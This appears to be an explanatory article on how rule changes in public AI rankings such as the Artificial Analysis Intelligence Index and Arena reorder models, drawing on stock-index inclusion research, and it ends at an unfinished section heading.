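# Rule Changes in Public AI Rankings: Stakes, Notice and Conflicts of Interest

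## How public AI rankings are made and who relies on them

A public AI ranking is a published list that orders AI models, mostly the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants, by some measure of quality. The evaluator is the organisation that runs the list and sets its rules, and a developer is a company or group with a model on the list. Two widely cited examples are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which a benchmarking company computes from test results, and Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley launched Arena in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it later operated as LMArena.

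Developers advertise their places in public AI rankings, companies consult the rankings before buying, and people bet on who will rank first. Each model's place depends on the evaluator's choices about which tests to run, how much each test counts, who marks the answers and which votes to keep. A change to any of these choices is a rule change, and it can reorder the models even when the models themselves have not changed.

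### The composite index

A composite index is a single score made by taking a weighted average of several tests:

score = (weight₁ × result₁) + (weight₂ × result₂) + … + (weightₙ × resultₙ)

The weights add up to 1. Suppose an index gives a coding test a weight of 0.6 and a science test a weight of 0.4. Model A gets 70 on coding and 40 on science, so its score is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58. Model B gets 50 on coding and 65 on science, so its score is 56 and A leads. With equal weights, A would score 55 and B 57.5, so B would lead. The evaluator has to judge which weights best reflect what users need, because this cannot be calculated.

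Artificial Analysis publishes the make-up of its index. Version 5.0.1 uses nine tests in four categories, and each category carries a quarter of the weight.

| Test | Category | Weight | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | Knowledge work | 15% | Panels of language models |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software tasks) | Knowledge work | 5% | Programmed checks |
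| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | Knowledge work | 5% | A language model with a marking scheme |
| FrontierCode (changes to real software) | Coding | 15% | Programmed tests and a language model |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Coding | 10% | Programmed tests |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 15% | Programmed tests |
| CritPt, hard subset (research physics) | Science | 10% | The test's official grading server |
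| AA-Omniscience (factual recall) | General | 15% | Accuracy (10%) and avoidance of false answers (5%) |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | General | 10% | A language model that compares answers |

Language models do some or all of the marking on tests that carry at least 45% of the weight. The judges for AA-Briefcase are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have models on the list. Artificial Analysis uses three judges instead of one to limit any bias towards a judge's own family of models.

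Some test results also need converting to fit the formula. AA-Briefcase produces a rating from head-to-head comparisons, and Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from it and divides by 2,000. A rating of 1,500 therefore counts as 50% and adds 7.5 points to the index. The company freezes a model's rating when it adds the model, but it may change the reference values as models improve.

Anyone can download the questions in GDP.pdf, but AutomationBench-AA has a private test set of 657 tasks. In a private test set, the evaluator keeps the questions or answers unpublished so that developers cannot train on them. This also prevents outsiders from checking the marking themselves.

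### The voting leaderboard

A voting leaderboard ranks AI models using people's choices between pairs of anonymous answers. A visitor to Arena types any prompt, reads two answers and votes for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast with the names visible do not affect the ranking.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain how these votes become scores. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each AI model gets a strength, written ξ, and the gap between two strengths gives the chance that a voter prefers A's answer to B's:

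P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξB − ξA))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. If voters choose A over B in 600 of 1,000 votes, the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the gap in strength is about 0.41. If B beats C by the same margin, the odds multiply, so A should beat C at odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two. With many models, a computer looks for the strengths that make all the recorded votes most probable. Chiang and colleagues also correct for the site showing some pairs more often than others.

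Arena rescales the strengths and adds 1,000 so that they look like chess ratings. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, call this "a purely cosmetic transformation". On the Elo scale used in chess, a lead of d points gives a 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) chance of winning. One unit of ξ equals about 174 Elo points (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10), so the 0.41 gap between A and B is a lead of about 70 points. A lead of 100 points gives a 64% chance of winning and a lead of 10 points only 51%, so neighbours on a leaderboard may be almost evenly matched.

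### Why a rank moves

The simplest reason a model falls in the rankings is that a competitor arrives. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which entered the Intelligence Index in third place with a score of 57. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) put it one point ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that dropped in rank without getting any worse. Competitors can arrive in quick succession. According to Artificial Analysis' headlines (2026), one new Claude model took first place on September 22 and another took second six days later.

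New data can also reorder models already on the list. Every score is an estimate from a limited sample of questions or votes, and the top-scoring model has usually had some luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analyzed 14 benchmarks. In 12 of them the leading tier held more than one model, so the data could not identify a single winner, and in seven, correcting for luck changed the top score by more than a percentage point. The choice of questions matters most where the gaps are small. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) compared models from different families that scored within one percentage point of each other. On four of five benchmarks, rescoring with a different selection of questions reversed more of these close pairs than chance would explain, although the overall rankings stayed stable.

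Fresh votes are also harder to interpret because the voters may change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose when the same voter was followed over time. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat. This is reassuring for rankings built on comparisons, but less so for any measure of how often people find an answer acceptable, because an unchanged model would seem to decline.

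The top scores on Artificial Analysis's index fell from 73 to about 50 in early 2026 because version 4.0 introduced harder tests, VentureBeat reported.

In practice, these causes occur together. In late 2023 LMSYS, the research group that then ran Arena, changed its statistical method and began to list dated versions of the same commercial model separately. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the March version of GPT-4 a rating of 1201 and the June version 1152, a gap that implies the March version would win about 57% of direct contests. LMSYS offered three possible explanations: voters or their prompts might have changed over the summer, the March version had never been compared with the newer models, or people did prefer the March version. To investigate, LMSYS put the March version back on the site and gathered 1,000 new votes, in which it still did well. An evaluator can run such a check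 only while the old model remains available.

### What an evaluator can change

Version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, three tests that developers had long quoted in their marketing. The replacements included office tasks and research-level physics.

**Weights.** In version 4.0, accuracy on AA-Omniscience and the avoidance of false answers each counted for 6.25% of the index. In version 5.0.1 they count for 10% and 5%. VentureBeat's figures for the earlier test show what the shift favours. Google's most accurate model answered 54% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 88%, which means that it mostly guessed when it did not know. Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 58%. Under the old weights the test adds 4.1 points to the Google model's index score and 5.3 to Claude's. Under the new weights it adds 6.0 and 6.4, and most of Claude's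 advantage is gone. (The test itself has also changed between the versions, so this isolates the weights alone.)

On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the language models it uses to grade answers. Scores rose slightly, and the order of the ranking stayed largely the same.

According to Chiang and colleagues, Arena discards conversations that mention a model or company by name and can look for voters with abnormal patterns. LMArena later introduced a reweighting for models with fewer votes. Changing these filters or weights changes which opinions count and by how much.

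Someone has to decide which models are eligible for a ranking. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 60 points but noted that it was unavailable. Claude Opus 4.8, with 56 points, was the highest-scoring model that customers could use. Which of the two counts as the leader depends on whether an unavailable model can be ranked first.

Chiang and colleagues ranked a model by counting the competitors that were clearly better, so models too close to separate could share a place. Arena now gives every model a unique rank and prints beside it a "rank spread", the best and worst places that the uncertainty allows. Even if the scores stay the same, readers who look only at the first column now see a winner and a runner-up where they would have seen a tie for first place.

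### Who acts on rankings

Developers' interest is the easiest to document because much of it is public. Maureen Zhang of Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, writes in *LMArena* that developers often cite high Arena ranks in press releases as outside validation. Zhang also counts more than 300 private tests of unreleased models by April 2025. In the best-known case, from that same month, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had customised to win human preference, which suggests that it expected customers to pay attention to the leaderboard. Arena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" what the model was (quoted on a software developer's blog, Willison, 2025). Arena also released more than 2,000 of the contested comparisons, added the version that Meta had made public, and revised its policies.

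The press also relies on these rankings. The newsletter article *GLM-5 Scales Up* announced a new Chinese model with its "top open-weights Intelligence Index score" in the headline. VentureBeat ran a news story about the revision of the index itself.

The evidence on business buyers is thinner. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, June 2025) reports on a survey of 100 chief information officers. According to a summary by SaaStr, a publication for software companies, outside benchmarks like Arena have become the new "Magic Quadrant", a reference to the charts the consultancy Gartner uses to sort software vendors. Buyers use these benchmarks to draw up a first list but still rely on their own tests. The survey came from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had a financial interest in the findings because it had co-led Arena's $100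 million funding round in May 2025.

Rankings have no such role in the same firm's next survey. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) attributes shifts between suppliers to better models, trust and existing contracts, and reports that 65% of the companies preferred established vendors where they could use them. A commentary in Fortune (2025) warns executives that choosing a model by leaderboard alone can be costly. Neither source measured how a high rank affects sales. It is therefore reasonable to believe that rankings shape shortlists, but the claim that a change of rank affects purchases is still unproven.

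South Korea's government put about 200 billion won ($136 million) into supporting teams that build national AI models, according to The Korea Times (2025). In August 2026 the science ministry chose three teams for the next stage. Motif Technologies was not among them, although it had recently drawn attention by coming first on the Intelligence Index, as Asia Business Daily (2026) reported. That was presumably first among the contestants, since Claude Opus 5 led the full list that month. The ranking did not decide the award, but the ministry does care how the country appears in international comparisons. In April 2026 it asked Stanford University to recheck its count of notable Korean models, and Stanford agreed to raise the figure from five to eight, according to Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026).

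Investors read the scores too. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz used Arena ratings to measure the pace of progress, noting that the best models had risen from 1287 to 1339 in four months. This commentary does not document any investment made or declined because of a rank.

### Fixed rules and changing rules

A ranking would soon lose its value if its evaluator avoided disputes by never changing the rules, because a test that every leading model passes cannot rank them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) describes benchmarks as saturating. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, models went from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in a year.

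Fixed tests are also easier to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) examined how much benchmark-specific training a model would need to change its rank. The models already near the top needed the least, and the result depended on how the evaluator combined the tests. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, ranking models by their ordinary average scored 0.57 on the study's measure of robustness, while ranking them by how often they beat the others scored 0.90. With the second method, however, the order of two models can depend on which other models are on the list.

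Frequent revision keeps a ranking informative. Artificial Analysis took its index from version 4.0 to 5.0.1 within 2026, and presented version 4.3 as an early instalment of version 5. Each revision may well have been an improvement. But in July 2026 the top three models came from three different companies and were within three points of each other. When margins are that small, the content and date of a revision may also determine which model leads, whether or not the evaluator intends it. The evaluator has the test results before anyone else, and can work out which model would come first under each version of the rules before announcing one.

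## Testing whether a listing itself moves money: evidence from stock indices

Good AI models tend to rank highly and sell well, so the popularity of the leading models does not show that the rankings brought them customers. Economists have worked on the same problem with stock indices since the 1980s. A stock index, such as the S&P 500, is a list of shares whose combined value tracks a market. An index provider, such as S&P Dow Jones Indices or MSCI, sets the index's rules and decides which companies belong in it. Share prices have often risen when companies joined an index, and economists call the price change that joining causes the "index inclusion effect."

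This research is useful because an index provider can change its list on a day when nothing has happened to the company itself. But index funds, which promise investors the same return as an index, have to buy whatever the provider adds, whereas very few people have to use an AI model because it ranks first.

### How an event study works

An event study compares how a share price moved around a dated event with how it would probably have moved otherwise. An index change has an announcement date, when the provider makes it public, and an effective date, when it enters the index. Before October 1989, S&P put changes into effect almost as soon as it announced them. Since then, it has announced them about five days ahead to ease the sudden pressure on prices.

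The researcher then estimates an expected return for those days. The simplest estimate is the return of the whole market. A more careful one allows for how strongly the share usually responds to the market:

expected return = α + (β × market return)

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here β is the share's usual sensitivity to the market and α is its usual return when the market does not move. If α is 0 and β is 1.2, the share should rise by 2.4% when the market rises by 2%. If it actually rises by 5%, the abnormal return is 2.6%. The researcher averages the abnormal returns of all the companies in the study for each day around the event, then adds up the daily averages.

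The choice of α and β matters because companies usually join an index after their shares have performed well. If researchers estimate α and β from that period, they will overestimate the share's expected return afterwards. *A re-examination of the index effect* (Kappou, Brooks and Ward, 2008) therefore calculates abnormal returns twice, once with estimates from the 250 trading days before the event and once with estimates from the 250 days after it.

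In November 1996, the Toronto Stock Exchange changed the weights in its main index, the TSE 300, without adding any companies, which makes the change an unusually clean test. Each company's weight depended on its public float, the shares that large owners do not hold. The exchange had excluded holdings of 15% or more from the float, and it raised that limit to 20%. This increased the float of 31 companies, and their average weight rose from 0.25% to 0.31% of the index. Funds that tracked the index had to buy more of those companies' shares.

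Kaul, Mehrotra and Morck (2000), in *Demand Curves for Stocks Do Slope Down*, compared these 31 shares with 261 others in the index whose float had not changed. In the week of the change, the 31 shares rose by 4.31% on average and the other 261 by 1.97%:

4.31% − 1.97% = 2.34%

Adjusting for each share's β, its sensitivity to market movements, reduces the gap from 2.34% to 2.07%. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Kaul and colleagues calculated the same difference for every week from January to October 1996. A gap above 1.66% would have been unusual in those ordinary weeks, so the 2.34% gap is hard to attribute to chance.

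They could also check whether investors had learned anything about the companies from the new rule. The exchange had announced it on August 6, three months earlier, and the prices of the 31 shares did not move unusually that week. Another 38 companies had the same change in their float but were not in the index, and their shares rose by only 1.73% in November, much like the comparison group. The extra gain therefore went only to companies whose shares the funds had to buy. Those funds were small by later standards, holding about 4% of the value of the index, and for a typical affected company they needed to buy the equivalent of six days' normal trading.

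### The first findings and their rival explanations

The economist Andrei Shleifer published one of the two founding studies in 1986. He found that companies joining the S&P 500 between 1976 and 1983 had an average abnormal return of 2.79%. The gain lasted at least ten days and was larger where index funds bought more. Lawrence Harris and Eitan Gurel published the other study the same year, covering additions from 1978 to 1983. They found a rise of 3.13% at the announcement, but the shares lost 2.49% over the next 29 trading days, according to Kaul and colleagues.

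Both studies found the jump, but they differ on whether it lasts, which is much harder to measure. If each share typically moves by 2% a day for reasons unrelated to the index, those movements build up to about 11% over 30 days (2% times the square root of 30). The average of 100 such shares then still has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, nearly as large as the effect. Kaul and colleagues had this problem in Toronto. Fifteen weeks after the rule change, the gain was still about 2%, but by then the data were also consistent with no remaining gain.

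Whether the gain lasts is important because the competing explanations make different predictions about it. Kappou and colleagues list five.

| Explanation | Why the price rises | Price later | Trading volume later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price pressure | Funds must buy at once, and sellers want a premium for supplying them | Falls back | Returns to normal |
| Lasting demand | Funds keep the shares, and no other share is a perfect replacement | Stays higher | Returns to normal |
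| Information | Investors take the listing as good news about the company | Stays higher | Returns to normal |
| Easier trading | More people trade the share, so buying and selling costs less | Stays higher | Stays higher |
| Recognition | Investors who had never considered the company begin to buy it | Stays higher; removal does less harm than listing did good | Returns to normal |

S&P has always denied that its choices carry information about a company's prospects, but some early results suggested that they do. Bonds of newly added companies rose in price too, although index funds do not buy those bonds. Shares of companies joining S&P's smaller supplementary indices, which no funds tracked, gained about as much as shares of those joining the S&P 500. However, Shleifer found that the gains were unrelated to S&P's own credit ratings. If investors had treated a listing as a certificate of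 quality, one would expect the largest gains for companies whose quality was in doubt.

The Toronto case largely rules out new information as the cause of the price gain, because the exchange had reclassified shareholdings that anyone could already look up. The gain also lasted after trading had calmed down, which counts against a quick reversal. Kaul and colleagues conclude that the funds' lasting demand raised the price.

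A change in eligibility rules can have a similar effect. In July 2002 S&P removed a group of foreign companies from the S&P 500 and replaced them with American ones. Kappou and colleagues report "a considerable and permanent fall in price" for the removed shares. This does not fit the recognition explanation, because investors do not forget a company when it leaves an index.

### Separating the listing from the company's success

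Most additions to the S&P 500 isolate the effect of listing much less well than the Toronto case, because a committee chooses the companies and tends to choose successful ones. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, *Is There an S&P 500 Index Effect?*, Kasch and Sarkar (2011) examined 403 companies that joined between October 1989 and October 2009. In the two years before joining, their market value had grown by an average of 56% more than the market. Their earnings per share rose by about 57% over the year before joining and the year they joined.

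Shares that have been rising strongly tend to keep rising for a while, whether or not the company joins an index. Kasch and Sarkar therefore matched each new member with companies that had performed about equally well but had not joined. The matched companies gained about as much in lasting value over the same period. Performance and analysts' forecasts from before the listing were enough to predict the new members' lasting gains. Kasch and Sarkar conclude that joining the index has no permanent effect on a company's value, although it may briefly lift the price.

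This is a serious objection to studies that credit the index with every later gain. It does not explain the jump in the days around a listing, and it does not apply to Toronto, where nobody selected companies for their success. The matched companies may also be an unfair comparison, because a committee may notice strengths that do not show up in past returns and earnings.

No committee chooses the companies in the Russell indices. Each May the provider ranks American companies by market value. The largest 1,000 form the Russell 1000, and the next 2,000 form the Russell 2000. Until 2007 the cutoff between them was strict, so a tiny difference in value decided which index a company near it joined. Companies ranked 990th and 1,010th are otherwise much alike, so researchers can compare them almost as if they had been assigned to an index at random, a method called regression discontinuity design.

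Larger companies get larger weights within each index. The company ranked 1,010th is therefore among the biggest in the Russell 2000 and attracts a good deal of index-fund money, while the one ranked 990th is among the smallest in the Russell 1000 and attracts little. Chang, Hong and Liskovich (2015), in *Regression Discontinuity and the Price Effects of Stock Market Indexing*, found that shares rose when they entered the Russell 2000 and fell when they left it. A company could thus gain by slipping from the list of large companies to the list of smaller ones. If prestige were driving the price, the result should have been the opposite. (The method is sensitive to how researchers rank the companies. Ranking them by the weights Russell publishes in June, instead of by their market value in May, brings selection back in and biases the results.)

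### How the effect declined

*The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2025) is the most complete account of the S&P 500. According to its published abstract, the average abnormal return for stocks added to the index fell from 7.4% in the 1990s to less than 1% over the past decade. The detailed figures below come from its accepted manuscript (Greenwood and Sammon, 2024).

They began with 967 additions and 854 deletions between 1980 and 2020. They left out companies involved in mergers, new listings and similar events within 100 days of the change, and companies they could not find in the records of fund holdings. This left 694 additions and 267 deletions. A check on the full set gave the same overall pattern. For each company, they took the return from the day before the announcement to the day after the change took effect, and subtracted the return of the S&P 500.

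| Period | Additions | Average abnormal return | Deletions | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 196 | 3.42% | 39 | −4.64% |
| 1990s | 134 | 7.39% | 56 | −16.11% |
| 2000s | 211 | 5.16% | 85 | −12.39% |
| 2010–2020 | 153 | 0.83% | 87 | −0.62% |

The figures differ a little between versions. The published abstract gives 0.1% for deletions in the last period, while the manuscript's table gives −0.62%. Harvard's record of Greenwood and Sammon's article gives 0.3% for recent additions. An earlier draft, Greenwood and Sammon (2022), gave 7.6% for additions and −16.6% for deletions in the 1990s. These differences don't affect the main result, because neither of the manuscript's averages for 2010–2020 is distinguishable from zero.

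S&P's own researchers reached a similar conclusion. They found that the median excess return on additions fell from 8.32% in 1995–1999 to −0.04% in 2011–2021, according to the trade-press article *S&P uncovers ‘index effect’ disappearing act*.

The decline is puzzling because forced buying grew over the same years. Funds tracking the S&P 500 bought about 0.15% of a typical new member's shares in 1990 and 7.5% in 2020. If prices had kept responding to each purchase as before, the effect should have grown too. Greenwood and Sammon test four possible explanations for the decline.

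The companies joining in the 2010s were smaller relative to the index than those in earlier decades, and they may have differed in other ways. Greenwood and Sammon adjusted for size, trading volume, analyst coverage and how easily traders could find a substitute for the share. Between the 1990s and the last period, the average gain on additions fell by 6.6 percentage points without the adjustment and 5.6 points with it. These characteristics therefore explain about 15% of the decline for additions and none of the decline for deletions.

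**Moves between two S&P indices.** Many companies join the S&P 500 from the S&P MidCap 400, an index of medium-sized companies. Funds tracking the S&P 500 then have to buy the shares, while funds tracking the MidCap 400 have to sell them. As the MidCap funds grew, their sales offset a growing share of the buying. In 2010–2020, index funds made net purchases of only 0.3% of the shares of a company moving up from the MidCap 400, compared with 5.6% for a company that came from outside.

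| Average abnormal return | 1995–1999 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined from outside | 10.2% | 8.8% | 5.4% |
| Moved up from the MidCap | 6.7% | 2.7% | −1.8% |
| Left both indices | −12.8% | −15.7% | −6.9% |
| Moved down to the MidCap | −0.2% | −4.1% | 0.1% |

Losses on deletion shrank in large part because more of the removed companies moved down to the MidCap. Only 6% did so in the late 1990s, compared with 87% in 2010–2020. With the late-1990s mix and each group's 2010–2020 returns, the average deletion would still have lost about 6.5%. For additions, the mix hardly changed, and returns fell both for companies that came from the MidCap and for those that did not.

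The "disappearing" effect is thus partly an average across two different groups of companies. Those that joined from outside still gained 5.4% on average. Greenwood and Sammon attribute the size of this figure to Tesla, which rose 53% between its announcement and its entry in 2020. But Tesla was one of about 56 companies in this group, and leaving it out lowers the average only to about 4.5%. Prices apparently still moved when funds had to make large net purchases.

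Traders who correctly predict an addition can buy the stock early, so some of the price gain may come before the announcement. Greenwood and Sammon found only mixed evidence for this. Added stocks gained 1.5% in the 20 days before the announcement in the 1990s and 2.4% in 2010–2020, an increase too small to explain the decline in the gain at announcement.

Greenwood and Sammon found that buying by index funds raised the prices of newly added stocks much less in 2010–2020 than in the late 1990s. They divided the average abnormal return by the percentage of each company's shares that index funds bought, net of sales. The price rise for each 1% of shares bought on net fell from 6.75% to 0.37%. At the earlier rate, the average net purchase in 2010–2020 (2.25% of the shares) would have raised prices by about 15%, but the actual rise was 0.8%. Measuring from 20 days before the announcement, to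 include early buyers, gives a smaller decline, by a factor of about 7 instead of about 18.

This last cause explains the most, but partly because it covers whatever the other three leave unexplained. Greenwood and Sammon have some direct evidence for it. In 2020, index funds bought 7.5% of the typical new member's shares, while the holdings of all large institutions together rose by only 0.65%, so other institutions must have been selling to the index funds. Banks and fund managers had also built specialist teams for these trades. Cheaper trading in general is a weaker explanation, because most of the fall in trading costs came before the effect disappeared.

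The decline is less certain outside the S&P 500. When Greenwood and Sammon pooled additions to five other indices, the average gain fell from 8.2% in the 2000s to 4.0% in the 2010s. For most of these indices taken separately, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance.

### What carries over to AI rankings

The average figures for stocks are a poor guide to how much a rank is worth to an AI developer, because the strongest results all involve buyers who had no choice. In Toronto, the shares that no index fund needed to buy did not gain. In the Russell indices, money went to the shares that funds had to buy, even when those were on the less prestigious list. Vijh and Wang (2022) found that shares moving up from the MidCap to the S&P 500 lost 2.48% relative to the market over the three days around the announcement, while shares moving down gained 1.37%. They attribute this to institutions'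 growing holdings in mid-sized companies. If being on the more famous list were valuable in itself, the shares moving up should not have fallen relative to the market.

An AI ranking could still have a larger effect than a stock index has today. When index funds push a share's price above what other investors think it is worth, those investors profit by selling, which brings the price back down. Nobody profits in this way from correcting an undeserved first place in an AI ranking. Investors have also usually studied a large company long before it joins the S&P 500, whereas many people choosing an AI model know little about the alternatives and may rely mainly on the ranking.

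Extra demand raises a company's share price because the number of shares is more or less fixed in the short run. For an AI model, extra demand would mainly increase use, because the developer sets the price and can usually serve more customers.

Rankings of colleges, hospitals and restaurants are a closer match to AI rankings than stock indices are, because their readers are free to ignore them. In *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (2013), Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith studied the U.S. News & World Report college rankings. A college that rose by one place received about 1% more applications. The rankings had no effect when the magazine listed colleges alphabetically, even though readers could see the quality data and the ranking method. Applicants apparently responded to the printed order and did not work it out for themselves. This suggests that an AI evaluator's choice between showing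 a tie and showing a first and second place could matter even when the scores are the same.

Devin Pope's *Reacting to Rankings* (2009) used the same magazine's hospital rankings to separate the effect of a hospital's rank from that of its quality. Each hospital had a detailed score as well as a rank, so Pope could hold the score constant. Changes in rank shifted the average hospital's number of non-emergency patients under Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, by about 5% from one year to the next.

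The best evidence for restaurants comes from the way the review site Yelp rounded average ratings to the nearest half star. A restaurant with an average of 3.24 displayed three stars, while one with 3.25 displayed three and a half. Luca compared restaurants on either side of such thresholds in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) and found that an extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9% for independent restaurants but had no effect for chains. In *Learning from the Crowd* (2012), Michael Anderson and Jeremy Magruder found that an extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often, with a larger effect where customers had few other sources of information.

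Together, these studies make it likely that an AI rank has some effect of its own, mainly for developers that buyers do not already know. A little-known laboratory would be like the independent restaurant, and OpenAI or Google like the chain. The effects are unlikely to be the same size, because a student cannot try out several colleges before applying, while a programmer can test three models in an afternoon for very little money. A large company may run weeks of trials before it signs a contract.

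### A test for AI rankings

Researchers can measure the effect of an AI ranking directly by comparing how much people use each model before and after a rule change, provided that the models stay the same. The evidence on AI buyers in the previous section includes no such test.

Index research has used this approach beyond Toronto. A Harvard Business School working paper by Marco Sammon and Chris Murray, *Primary Capital Market Transactions and Index Funds* (2024), uses a 2017 rule change by the index provider CRSP to study how expected buying by index funds affects newly listed companies. For AI, the researcher would compare models that the new rule moved up with models that it left in place:

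effect = (change in use of the models that moved up) − (change in use of the models that stayed)

Suppose use of the first group grows by 12% in the four weeks after the change and use of the second group grows by 7%. The second group shows how much use would probably have grown anyway, so the estimated effect is the difference, five percentage points.

Several 2026 changes to the Intelligence Index could be used as test events, including the introduction of version 4.0. The switch to new grading models on August 6 left the order largely unchanged, so it can serve as a check. If the method finds a large effect there, something other than rank is driving the result. For each event, the researcher needs the ranking that the old rules would have produced on the same day, so that the effect of a new competitor's arrival is not mistaken for the effect of the rule change.

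The study should include only models whose version and price stayed fixed throughout. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so versions identified by date are the safest choice.

OpenRouter, which passes requests to many developers' models, publishes each model's usage in tokens (pieces of text). Its customers can switch models by changing a line of code, so they probably react to rankings more than a company with a yearly contract does. Developers' own sales records would be better evidence about business buyers, but the developers would have to agree to share them.

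A ranking change, like a share's addition to an index, may be announced on one date and take effect on another, so the researcher should measure around both. The researcher should also check the weeks before the announcement, because if the models that later moved up were already gaining users faster than the others, the two groups were never comparable. Kasch and Sarkar found this problem in the studies of the S&P 500.

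Competition between the models makes the simple comparison misleading. Suppose two models have 100 users each and three people switch to the one that moved up. That model now has 103 users and the other has 97, so the formula gives a difference of six percentage points, although the model that moved up gained only three percent. Stock researchers can mostly ignore this, because the other 261 companies in the Toronto index lost only a little of their weight. An AI study should also report each model's share of total use, which counts every switch once.

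Statistical certainty will be hard to reach because all the models affected by a rule change share the same week of news. Even if a change moves 30 models at once, they do not amount to 30 separate experiments. Kaul and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing their result with ordinary weeks. An AI study can do the same, but it would need rule changes that fell in quiet periods. In July 2026, when developers launched four leading models in eight days, nobody could have separated the effect of a new rule from that of the launches.

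Even a clear result would not show that rank itself affects use, because a new version of an index may be a better guide to quality, and users who follow it may be choosing well. A researcher can isolate the effect of rank by comparing models with nearly equal scores, much as Luca used Yelp's half stars. If two models are a fraction of a point apart, their order is almost no evidence of which is better, so any extra use of the leader comes from its position on the page.

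An evaluator could answer that narrower question with an experiment on its own website. When two models' scores are too close to separate, it could show half its visitors, chosen at random, one order and the rest the other, then count how many click through to each developer. This would measure clicks rather than purchases, but the researcher would not have to wait for the next rule change.

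## Measuring how much a rule change moved a ranking

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored no better on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index than the model it succeeded. By September 9 it was tied for first. Artificial Analysis had revised the index twice in between, and no new version of Astra had come out. The published scores and weights are detailed enough to work out where most of the change came from.

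### The index's versions in 2026

Artificial Analysis started the index in January 2024 and reached version 3.0 in September 2025. It issued nine versions in 2026, four of them in September.

| Version | Start | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Replaces three older tests with harder ones | Top scores fall from 73 to about 50 |
| 4.1 | June 16 | Upgrades three tests, removes one, gives more weight to multi-step tasks with tools | Claude Fable 5 stays first, with 60 |
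| 4.1.1 | August 6 | Changes the models that grade three tests | Most models move by less than a point |
| 4.2 | September 4 | Adds AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, removes GPQA Diamond, regrades others | Astra moves from level with its predecessor to 4 points ahead |
| 4.3 | By September 9 | Replaces two tests | Astra ties for first place, with 53 |
| 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 | September | Change the judges and the statistical method for head-to-head ratings | Order on the refitted tests stays largely the same |
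| 5.0 | October 27 | Adds two tests, upgrades three, removes three | The best open-weight model goes from 3 points behind the leader to 12 |
| 5.0.1 | November | Regrades a physics test | Astra stays at 57 |

Even the August patch changed scores by a lot compared with the gaps between the top models. Before the patch, Claude Opus 5 had 61 points, Claude Fable 5 had 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 59, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Artificial Analysis reported that the biggest gain from the new graders was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. That is more than the two points between first and third place. Opus 5 and Sol each rose by about two points, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

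### Astra's first week

Astra originally scored 61 under version 4.1.1, the same as its predecessor, Sol. Artificial Analysis' launch-day page, *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, listed Astra eighth of 202 entries, counting each effort setting (how much computing a model does before it answers) as a separate entry. Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) quotes the evaluator's launch text, which placed Astra five points below Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Artificial Analysis' own article, *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), is now dated September 9 and gives the newer scores.

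Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 on September 4. Astra now ranked second, behind Fable 5.1. Version 4.3 followed within five days, and the two models were then tied.

| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

Every score fell because the new tests were harder, so it is more useful to compare how far each model fell. Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sol lost 13 points on average and Astra lost 8, so Astra gained about five points relative to them. Those three kept their order, and no gap between them changed by more than two points. Astra overtook Opus 5, caught up with Fable 5.1 and pulled away from Sol. It also overtook Muse Spark 1.3, which scored 48.

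Astra must therefore have had unusual results, with weaknesses in what the old index tested and strengths in what the new one added. To find these weaknesses and strengths, we have to go through the index test by test.

### Splitting a change into weights and tests

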